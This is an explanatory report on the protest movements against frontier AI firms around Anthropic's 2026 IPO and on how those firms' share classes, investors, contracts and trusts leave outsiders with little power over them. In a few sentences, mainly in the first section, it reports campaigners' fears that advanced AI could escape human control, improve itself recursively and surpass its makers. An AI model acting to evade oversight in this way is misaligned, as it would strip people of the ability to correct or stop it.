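# Can outside public movements constrain AI firms controlled by investors and founders?

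## Who is campaigning against frontier AI development, and what do they want?

Since 2023, a growing number of organisations have campaigned to slow, stop or redirect the development of the most powerful AI systems. They target a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Founders, special trusts and large investors hold most of the votes in these companies, and the campaigners hold practically none. So it is unclear whether people with no vote or job at an AI company can change what it does.

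Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that the rocket company SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). While Anthropic's executives applauded the opening bell inside the Nasdaq building in Times Square, several dozen people rallied outside against the sale. Police arrested four who sat down at the entrance, Pak (2026) reported in *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square*. In San Francisco, more than 100 people gathered at the company's headquarters, where Pho (2026) saw police handcuff four more for blocking the doors, as described in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*. The protests had no visible effect on the share price that day. AP's *Anthropic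 Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026) reports that the shares closed up 17%, at $97.17.

The protests did not necessarily fail. A sit-in cannot stop a share sale of that size, and most of the protesters also wanted other things. Accounts of what they wanted vary considerably.

### Some terms

An *outside movement* here means organised public pressure by people who do not own, run or work for the firms they target. Some cases are borderline. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that the crowd included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. Similarly, a teacher whose pension fund buys a firm's shares owns a small part of that firm without having chosen to. A *frontier AI firm* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Young frontier AI firms have relied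 largely on private investment, including *venture capital*, which is money from funds that buy stakes in young private companies and profit when they sell those stakes or the company lists on a stock exchange. A company's first sale of shares to the general public is its *initial public offering*, or IPO.

A *constraint* is a change in a firm's conduct that the firm would not otherwise have made. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. If Anthropic slows down because Amodei already wanted to, outside campaigners have not constrained it.

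Constraints come in three degrees. The mildest is a *concession* on one practice, such as dropping a military contract or agreeing to pay for a data centre's power lines. A *binding condition* is a limit on development that the company cannot waive when it becomes inconvenient, such as a law that forbids training a stronger model until outside testers have passed the last one. A *halt* means that the company stops building more powerful systems, either temporarily or permanently. Campaigners often chant for a halt, but their written plans describe a binding condition.

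### Pause or ban

The oldest of these demands comes from people who think advanced AI could escape human control and kill much or all of humanity. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. More than 100,000 people have signed that statement.

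PauseAI makes a similar demand through public protests. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and a year later it held protests in thirteen countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul. It wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general systems, an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and permission to train only where a developer can guarantee safety, which would at least in principle allow training to resume. ControlAI, a London group, also seeks a ban on superintelligence but mainly lobbies legislators. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules.

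Stop AI, founded in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, seeks to ban the development of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Its members block office doors and accept arrest. On 19 November, police in San Francisco took away four people, including co-founder Guido Reichstadter. In late 2025 the group expelled another co-founder after one of its leaders accused the man of punching him. The expelled co-founder then disappeared, and Stop AI warned the police and OpenAI that he might be violent. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack occurred.

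The crowd at the November protest had a narrower demand. They wanted a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, the process in which AI systems design and train their own successors. This would halt one line of research, the one that worries this wing most because each generation of AI could speed up the next.

### Freeze

Irreplaceable launched in August 2026. Its founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). It combines the safety case with complaints that far more people already have, about lost jobs, electricity bills, surveillance, the climate and what chatbots do to children. On its website, it sums up its aims as "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". Of these, the slowdown concerns existential risk and the stake concerns who gets the money.

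On 20 October 2026, Irreplaceable held a national walkout under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". The slogan takes the word "freeze" from the campaign against nuclear weapons of the early 1980s, which Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* names as its model. Participants asked for a pause in development so that the public and Congress could set rules. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported before the walkout that students in Boston planned to ask for a national freeze and more public oversight.

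The slogan calls for an immediate halt, but Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets a slower timetable. The group means to build a base in 2026, assemble a coalition around a federal agenda in 2027, and press every candidate in the 2028 elections. It would then push a new president and Congress to legislate in 2029, with binding rules enacted by 1 January 2030. Those rules would include a legal barrier to AI that endangers people and the planet. In this report's terms, that is a binding condition more than three years away. Movements commonly ask for more than they expect, so the difference is not dishonest, but anyone judging whether the campaign has worked should know whether they are measuring it against the slogan or the plan.

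### Shares and subscriptions

Several of the groups outside Nasdaq had financial objections. One of them, Stop Funding Billionaires, argues that the IPO moves risk from insiders to savers. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) explains the group's reasoning. Investors who bought before the listing can cash out, while pension plans put much of their money into index funds, which buy whatever shares make up a market index. The plans therefore end up holding Anthropic whether or not their managers think it is worth the price. If the price collapses, teachers and firefighters bear the loss. The campaign wants institutions not to invest in the AI firms and the government to refuse a bailout.

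The same coalition had protested at Anthropic's New York office earlier in the month. About a dozen people entered the lobby with a "Block the IPO" banner while another dozen or two stood outside (Pak, 2026, *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC*). On the eve of the listing, a petition circulated against it. Its backers accused Anthropic of retreating from its promises on regulation (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*).

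QuitGPT asks ordinary people to stop using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Its objections are largely political. According to *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026), Kenny Moll, an activist with QuitGPT and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, spoke outside Nasdaq about the environment, surveillance and the firms' closeness to the government. A boycott over these issues most naturally ends in a concession, and a company could address every complaint while continuing to train larger models.

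The protest had no single demand, and other speakers that morning raised further concerns. A member of ACT UP, which began as an AIDS campaign, objected to hospitals replacing staff with AI. Bryce Rogers, from a group called Resisting Automated Disempowerment, complained that the sale was going ahead without enough information about the technology's risks. He also praised New York's new AI safety law and asked for more like it. Hendrix found signs reading "Freeze AI" beside signs reading "Stop Tech Oligarchs".

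### Members on paper, people in the street

The widest coalition exists mainly as a document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement on keeping people in charge of AI that more than 40 organisations have endorsed. Endorsers include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology arm of the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Few causes in American politics have such varied support. Another coalition, Irreplaceable, had 22 partners by mid-October, including National Nurses United and the Women's March. Three organisations (Public Citizen, UltraViolet and Evitable) are in both coalitions.

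The teachers' federation has about 1.8 million members and SAG-AFTRA about 160,000, but the walkout drew far fewer people. KQED reported that about two dozen came to OpenAI's San Francisco office that day, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) put the turnout at one state college north of New York City at dozens. Rallies took place across 50 cities and campuses. If the rest drew between 20 and 60 people each, total turnout was between about one and three thousand. This is a guess based on two sites, and a few large rallies would make it too low, but they would have to be very large to bring the total to even one percent of the teachers' federation's membership. Irreplaceable's own benchmark is the million people who filled Central Park in June 1982.

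Part of the gap arises because union officers can sign a declaration that their members never hear of. Endorsement takes an organisation little effort, so a list of endorsers is weak evidence of how many members would skip work, change their vote or cancel a subscription over AI. But small crowds don't prove that few people care. Irreplaceable was only two months old in October, and a four-person sit-in is meant to attract media coverage. The coalitions have probably shown that they can agree on a text, but not yet that they can mobilise their members.

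Reliable budget figures for these campaigns are scarce, but one is available from electoral politics. In June 2026, tech workers and unions launched the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, which is a committee that may spend without limit on elections. It had $5 million, compared with more than $100 million from Silicon Valley donors supporting candidates friendly to the industry, according to Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*. Some of its backers work in the industry, so it isn't purely an outside movement.

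### Where the demands pull apart

The sharpest conflict is between people who think AI is overpriced and people who fear how capable it could become. James Inniss, an organiser with New York Communities for Change, told the crowd at Nasdaq that Anthropic was a threat "not Terminator-Skynet-style, even though that might be true, but pension fund-style". Protesters in San Francisco that same afternoon feared that AI would surpass its makers.

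Both claims could be right, since a company's shares can be overpriced while its technology is dangerous. Railway investors in the nineteenth century lost fortunes on lines that went on to transform the countries they crossed. But in practice the two claims can push investors in opposite directions. A pension trustee who hears that Anthropic is a bad investment has a reason to stay away that fits her legal duty to savers. If she hears instead that the company may soon automate most human work, she might buy more on purely financial grounds.

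The two camps should also feel differently about a crash. A collapse in investment would slow AI development, perhaps more probably than anything else would, which people who fear superintelligence want, but it is also the outcome that people worried about pensions fear. One of the people arrested at Nasdaq combined both positions in one demand: "freeze reckless AI development and don't bail out Big Tech". Yet a freeze would very likely sink the share price. Once index funds hold the shares, savers would lose money, and refusing a bailout would leave them with the loss. The demand is most consistent if pension funds don't buy the shares in the first place, which is what the finance campaigners want, but that gets harder every month after the listing.

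The groups also disagree about how to treat the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable's walkout page quotes Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and an Anthropic safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The safety wing finds such warnings credible because they go against the companies' interests. Others suspect, with some reason, that they are advertising. The documents for Anthropic's share sale warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Pho took this to be part of the selling point. In September, Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, used the title of its *Statement* (2026) to urge readers not to trust "the AI bros" but to take the danger seriously anyway. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how to respond when an executive asks for the same slowdown as the protesters.

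The campaigns also differ in what would satisfy them. PauseAI could in principle accept a system whose developer had shown it to be safe. Stop AI would not, and neither would a nurse whose hospital plans to replace her with it. A safe and reliable system may be worse for her. A firm facing all these groups can look for the easiest to satisfy. It might pay for its own electricity or drop a surveillance customer, which would be a real gain for some campaigners, but its training runs would continue.

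They also disagree about timing. Anthropic warns on its website, as quoted by KQED, that recursive self-improvement could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The protesters in San Francisco wanted it banned immediately. If the company is right, rules that take effect in 2030 could come after firms have already built self-improving systems.

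## Who owns and controls the frontier AI firms?

At most frontier AI firms, the investors who fund the company do not run it, though campaigners against AI companies often assume they do. When Anthropic listed, Amazon owned 14.6% of its stock and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Together they have invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, but neither can vote those shares on ordinary matters.

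A share normally gives its owner a claim on profits and a vote. Shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. In a company with one kind of share, someone who supplies most of the money ends up with most of the votes and can choose the board. *Multi-class shares* carry unequal votes, so the person who supplies most of the money may not get most of the votes. In a common version, founders keep shares with ten votes each and everyone else gets one vote per share. A founder then needs just over one-eleventh of the shares to outvote all the other holders combined. A company can also give a trust or foundation the right to appoint directors, in which case even a majority of shareholder votes doesn't win control of the board.

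### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic set out five classes of stock in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. It kept the same terms in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began.

The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each and a claim on profits. Class N shares, held mainly by business partners such as Amazon and Google, carry the same claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. The single Class F share belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, but no claim on profits. Employees other than the co-founders get Class E shares, which carry a vote on a few matters and no claim on profits. The single Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees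 have no financial stake in the firm and use the share to elect four of the seven directors.

Suppose that every Class A holder votes for a resolution asking Anthropic to stop training larger models, and the founders' company votes against it. The resolution loses by 50.1% to 49.9%. Issuing more shares would not help, because the Class F share carries a fixed percentage of the vote and not a fixed number of votes. If there are *A* votes in Class A, then Class F has *F* votes, where

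*F* / (*F* + *A*) = 0.501, so *F* ≈ 1.004 × *A*.

For every thousand Class A shares that Anthropic adds, the founders' single share gains about 1,004 votes.

The true margin is wider because the founders also own Class A shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has about 240 million, which comes to about 1.7 billion between them. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the total, so there are about 13.3 billion shares. Amazon, Google, the other suppliers that bought in alongside the IPO and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund hold at least 4.7 billion non-voting shares. At most about 8.5 billion shares are therefore Class A, and the founders own roughly a fifth of them. With those shares included, the founders would outvote a united opposition by about 60% to 40%. The 980 million shares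 in the public offering carry only about 6% of the general vote.

Even if outside shareholders could win the general vote, they would not control the board, because that vote elects only three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against combining the founders' 50.1% and the trust's four seats into one total. The founders can't choose a majority of the board, and the trust has no say in general shareholder votes.

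The founders could lose control of the general vote in two ways. If a majority of them cannot agree how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which would leave the decision to ordinary shareholders. The share also lapses once the company has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, notes that this "could be five years from now or thirty". Selling stock doesn't make the share lapse sooner. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and still share control of the vote.

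Class N holders cannot change the balance of votes by selling their shares either. If Amazon sold its stake to pension funds, those shares would generally turn into Class A and gain votes, but Class A holders together would still have 49.9% of the votes.

Anthropic told buyers in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. It also disclosed that it is a *controlled company*, meaning a listed company that may skip some of the exchange's governance rules because one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan to give the founders this control.

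Investors accept unequal voting rights mostly because the companies they most want to own can insist on them. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founder control may not have caused this, since the most promising companies are also best able to refuse investors a vote, but those returns give investors little reason to hold out for equal votes.

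### The other four

OpenAI separates money from control differently. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every director, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft had a slightly larger stake, about 27%, but no comparable power over the board. Later funding rounds have probably diluted Microsoft's stake.

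xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, no longer stands alone. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies SpaceX as its owner, and PitchBook (2026) treats it as a SpaceX division. So anyone who buys SpaceX shares for the rockets also buys a frontier AI firm. Before the merger and the June listing, Musk owned about 42% of SpaceX and had about 79% of the votes. Both events changed the share count, so these numbers are out of date, although Musk would have had to give up a great many votes to lose the majority.

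Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, went public long before the current AI boom. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet through shares that carry ten votes each, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta the same way. Unlike Anthropic's founders, they lose votes as they sell or give away those shares. Zuckerberg's position may have changed this year. A headline alongside Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Meta created a new class of stock after he told directors he might leave California over a wealth tax.

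| Firm | Who has the money at stake | Who has the general votes | Who picks the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (November 2026) | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, its Public Benefit Fund 6.5%, each co-founder about 2% | Founders' company 50.1%, all Class A holders 49.9% | Trust picks four, general vote picks three |
| OpenAI (private) | OpenAI Foundation 26%; Microsoft about 27% in October 2025 | No public breakdown | OpenAI Foundation picks all |
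| SpaceX, including xAI | Musk about 42% before the merger and listing | Musk about 79% at that time | Shareholders, and so in practice Musk |
| Alphabet (2025) | Page and Brin roughly a tenth | Page and Brin just over half | Shareholders, and so in practice Page and Brin |
| Meta (2025) | Zuckerberg about 13% | Zuckerberg about 61% | Shareholders, and so in practice Zuckerberg |

No venture capital firm appears in the table, although several made early investments in these companies. Campaigners who blame venture capital might reply that these firms shape a company through the terms of their investment, long before it goes public.

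### How venture finance rewards growth

A venture firm raises a fund from *limited partners*, institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, and usually promises to return their money within about ten years. It must sell its stakes in companies before the fund ends, and it generally keeps about a fifth of the profit.

Most of the companies a venture fund backs fail or do only moderately well, so most of its return has to come from a few big winners. Ignoring fees, a fund that puts $10 million into each of ten companies needs to get back $300 million to triple its money. If five of the companies fail and four return $15 million each, the last one has to return $240 million, or 24 times what the fund put into it.

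This affects how the fund wants all its companies to behave, since it doesn't know in advance which will be the winner. Suppose the fund has a $10 million stake in a company that must choose between two plans. The cautious plan is sure to double the stake, while the reckless plan has a one-in-eight chance of multiplying it by 24 and otherwise leaves it worthless. The reckless plan is worth $30 million on average and the cautious one $20 million. A founder with all her wealth in the company might well prefer the cautious plan, but the fund has nine other investments and can afford to prefer the reckless one. The fund's calculation doesn't include any risk the reckless plan poses to the public.

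Delay also lowers investors' returns. An investment that triples in ten years returns 11.6% a year. If the company pauses for two years and then reaches the same value, the return falls to 9.6%, and the fund may have to ask its limited partners for more time.

Venture investors also usually negotiate a *liquidation preference*, the right to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything if the company is sold. Say an investor pays $200 million for 20% of a company, valuing it at $1 billion. If the company later sells for $300 million, the investor takes the first $200 million, and the founders and staff, who own 80%, share the remaining $100 million. They get their full 80% only if the price reaches $1 billion, so raising money at a high valuation gives managers a strong reason to make the company worth at least that much.

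Finally, venture investors often get a board seat and a veto over some decisions. Anthropic had a director of this kind before its IPO. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a seven-member board on which holders of voting preferred shares, the type that investors in private companies usually buy, elected one director, common shareholders elected two, and the trust elected four. Under earlier versions of the company's charter, certain matters needed the approval of either the preferred shareholders' director or 61% of the board, which meant five votes. That director could therefore sometimes approve a decision that a bare majority could not, but could not force a decision through if five of the other six directors opposed it.

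### Suppliers, sovereign funds and debt

That account of venture finance fits a company that raises tens of millions of dollars from a few specialist funds, but it fits Anthropic less well with each round. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors including the venture firms Lightspeed and General Catalyst, the asset managers Fidelity and BlackRock, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Sovereign funds and large asset managers were prominent again in the company's last big private round before the IPO, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*.

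Sovereign and pension funds can usually hold a stake for decades, so a two-year pause would not run past the end of a fund's life. They still want high returns, but they don't need Anthropic to make up for losses on nine failed investments. Liquidation preferences also matter less now, because preferred shares normally convert into ordinary shares when a company lists.

The investors with the most at stake in Anthropic are now its suppliers. Alongside the IPO, seven technology companies bought $26 billion of non-voting stock: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Zinner points out that five of them already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that the $26 billion bought 313 million shares at the IPO price of $83 each. Amazon holds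 notes that it can exchange for shares under certain conditions. A full exchange would raise its stake to 23.6% without another purchase, but would still give it no general vote.

Unlike a venture fund, a supplier that owns shares in an AI firm benefits from the firm's growth even if the shares never rise. When Anthropic trains a bigger model, it rents more machines, and the supplier earns money on the rent. Broadcom's position is the most complicated because it supplies computing equipment, offers Anthropic financing to help pay for using it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock.

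But suppliers may not always want Anthropic to go faster. Google sells its own AI model, Gemini, to many of the same customers. If Anthropic paused alone, Google's $147 billion stake in it would probably lose value, while Google's own AI business would probably gain customers. Anthropic wrote in its final prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Nobody outside those companies can be confident how they would weigh those interests.

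Suppliers also have contracts with Anthropic, which may matter more than their lack of voting rights. The contracts set the conditions under which Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it stops paying rent. Zinner cautions that having contractual rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

### What $900 billion of commitments does to a pause

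By November, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. The company expects a total of $451.6 billion to fall due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest over the following fifteen years.

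Not all of these commitments are fixed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), working from a slightly earlier total, reports that $213.8 billion depended on conditions or came with termination rights, which leaves about $680 billion that looks firm. PitchBook notes that either side can end Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX at 90 days' notice. Under the largest contracts, Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity.

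Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that most of the company's business customers pay according to how much they use, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. The company concludes in its prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Even founders who never had a venture investor on their board would feel the same pressure under these contracts.

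A pause in training would be expensive for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, which includes future models, and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers. About 80% of its computing money therefore went on the activity that most of the safety campaigners want to halt. If next year's $70.7 billion were divided the same way, a one-year halt to all of that research would leave Anthropic paying about $57 billion for machines it could not use for their main purpose. It could use some of them to serve more customers or for safety research, but it would probably still waste tens of billions of dollars.

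Customers might also leave for a rival with a better model. How many leave depends heavily on whether rivals pause too. If all the frontier firms stopped together, customers would have fewer reasons to switch, but the firms would still owe rent.

Anthropic could afford a pause for a while. It expects to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales, which comprise the largest IPO on record and a sale to suppliers. That would cover all of next year's commitments with $46 billion left over. Anthropic would also keep earning revenue from its existing models, which brought in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A later pause would be harder to afford. Scheduled commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, so the November proceeds would cover only about one year of them. Irreplaceable's target date for binding rules, January 2030, falls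 when these commitments will be near their highest. If revenue keeps growing quickly, they may be manageable by then, but Anthropic would also have more revenue to lose by stopping.

Anthropic did choose these contracts. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth scenario it expects to beat about nine times in ten, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. Vonk also points to a promise in the founders' letter that Anthropic may move more slowly for safety's sake, even if it loses ground to competitors. The founders have the votes to keep that promise, but each new contract makes slowing down more expensive.

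OpenAI faces much the same problem. In November 2025, Altman said the company had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years. Alphabet and Meta can pay for much of their AI spending from advertising, so a pause would be easier for them to survive. But Axios reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.

### Are venture investors in control?

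Venture investors don't control the frontier AI firms in a strict sense. They don't hold a majority of the votes at Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet or Meta, and they can't choose the board at OpenAI. They lost their separately elected director at Anthropic when the company listed. A venture capitalist who is persuaded that AI is dangerous still can't win a vote on it at most of these companies.

Investors have some leverage over a company that spends more than it earns, because it has to keep attracting money and they can refuse to supply it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal authority to fire Altman, but he was back within four days after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The investors' influence is hard to separate from the employees', but people with no formal power over the board clearly helped reverse its decision.

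Withholding investment gives investors the most leverage over a private company that will soon need more cash. This applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which has just raised over $100 billion. The leverage also depends on investors acting together, because when investors want more shares than a funding round offers, another fund can take the place of one that withdraws over safety.

Founders largely control Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta, though Anthropic's funding comes from its suppliers. OpenAI answers to its foundation's directors, at least on paper. Counting Anthropic's founders and trustees, OpenAI's foundation directors, Musk, Page, Brin and Zuckerberg, probably fewer than thirty people hold the decisive votes or appointment rights across the five firms. Campaigners cannot outvote these people, so they would have to persuade them, make continuing more expensive than stopping,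 or get a government to overrule them.

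## Do public-benefit structures give outsiders a hold on these firms?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'. This duty mostly doesn't give the public a legal claim on how the companies behave. Outsiders helped change OpenAI's structure in 2025, but they relied on the older law of charities.

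### What directors owe the public

Anthropic's prospectus lists three things its directors must balance: the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law, which governs both companies, doesn't rank the three. It protects a balancing decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and reached a result that some person of sound judgment could approve.

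Suppose Anthropic's safety staff want two more months to test a model, and the board discusses the danger, the lost revenue and the benefits to users, then releases it anyway. People whom the model later harms may be able to sue the company over that harm. They can't sue the directors for balancing these interests badly, because Delaware gives that right only to shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

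Anthropic's listing made this kind of lawsuit much easier to start. At the first day's closing price, 2% of the company was worth about $26 billion, while $2 million bought about 20,600 shares. A union pension fund could easily hold that many, and smaller holders can pool their shares. But shareholders who sued would probably lose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that there has been very little public litigation of this sort and that courts defer heavily to directors. Directors also have wide leeway to decide what counts as a benefit to society, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

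The legal form is more useful to directors who already want to be careful than to outsiders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that Elon Musk had offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other factors. The difference is small in everyday decisions because, as the *Harvard Law Review* chapter points out, courts rarely second-guess an ordinary company's board either.

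A company can also give up its public-benefit status. Musk founded xAI as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2023, but the company had dropped the designation by May 2024, when he was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic has a further safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's board appointed the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so no outside body nominates or confirms them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

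Lichtenberg lists four current trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty in late October. None of the four made a career in AI safety research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

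The trust has not always had its majority on the board. Vas Narasimhan, the Novartis chief executive, joined as one of its four directors only in mid-April 2026, and another, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, so all four seats were full for less than seven weeks. On 7 October, loops found Kreps's seat still empty. While it was empty, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The trustees could have filled the seat but didn't for at least four months. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that, under the charter Anthropic proposed for the listing, one of the trust's four appointments needs additional approval. If that were refused, the trust could fill only three of the seven seats.

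Trustees don't manage Anthropic or set its strategy, but they have one direct say over dangerous models under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling them. Normally the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough to go ahead. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose much of the same risk anyway, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report, Sharma writes. This matters because firms in a race can nearly always make that argument. However, Anthropic can rewrite the policy.

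If the trustees neglected their job, almost nobody outside could take them to court. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can enforce the trust agreement. Outside shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them until the case ends. Nobody who bought in the public offering could qualify before November 2027. If only Class A shares count, the threshold could be as high as 850 million shares, which is nearly nine-tenths of all the shares in the offering and was worth about $83 billion at the first day's close. An investor that large would also be unlikely to sue on the public's behalf. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argued, before Anthropic published the agreement, that shareholders might sue trustees who hurt the company, but presumably not trustees who let through something unsafe and profitable.

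### Who can dissolve the trust?

*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Now all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights must agree, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Any one co-founder can therefore keep the trust in place, and Amazon and Google can't force it out because their stock is non-voting.

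The shareholder vote may or may not be a real check, depending on which shares count, and NPR's account doesn't separate the classes. If the founders' Class F shares count at their usual 50.1%, the founders alone have a majority. If only Class A votes, they have about a fifth of the vote and need allies. Employees might be those allies, for example through their Class E shares, which can vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which suggests that Class E shares can vote on dissolving it.

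Employees also own a great deal of ordinary stock. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in equity. If that figure excludes the founders' holdings and is mostly Class A stock, founders and staff together own nearly half of Class A. Many small shareholders never vote, so founders and staff could probably win even a Class A vote.

Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, worries about this alliance. He imagines a dispute over whether to release a very advanced model or delay it a couple of months for extra tests. If the trust's directors insist on waiting, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights", he told NPR. They would have a financial reason to do so, because each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion and, even if the $232 billion includes those stakes, the other employees have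 more than $10 million each on average.

However, the founders seem unlikely to dissolve the trust. They designed it, have pledged to give away most of their equity, and would all have to agree to dissolve it. Many of their staff also joined because they took the dangers of AI seriously. The possibility of dissolution could still influence the trustees, who may avoid a fight with the founders if they expect to lose.

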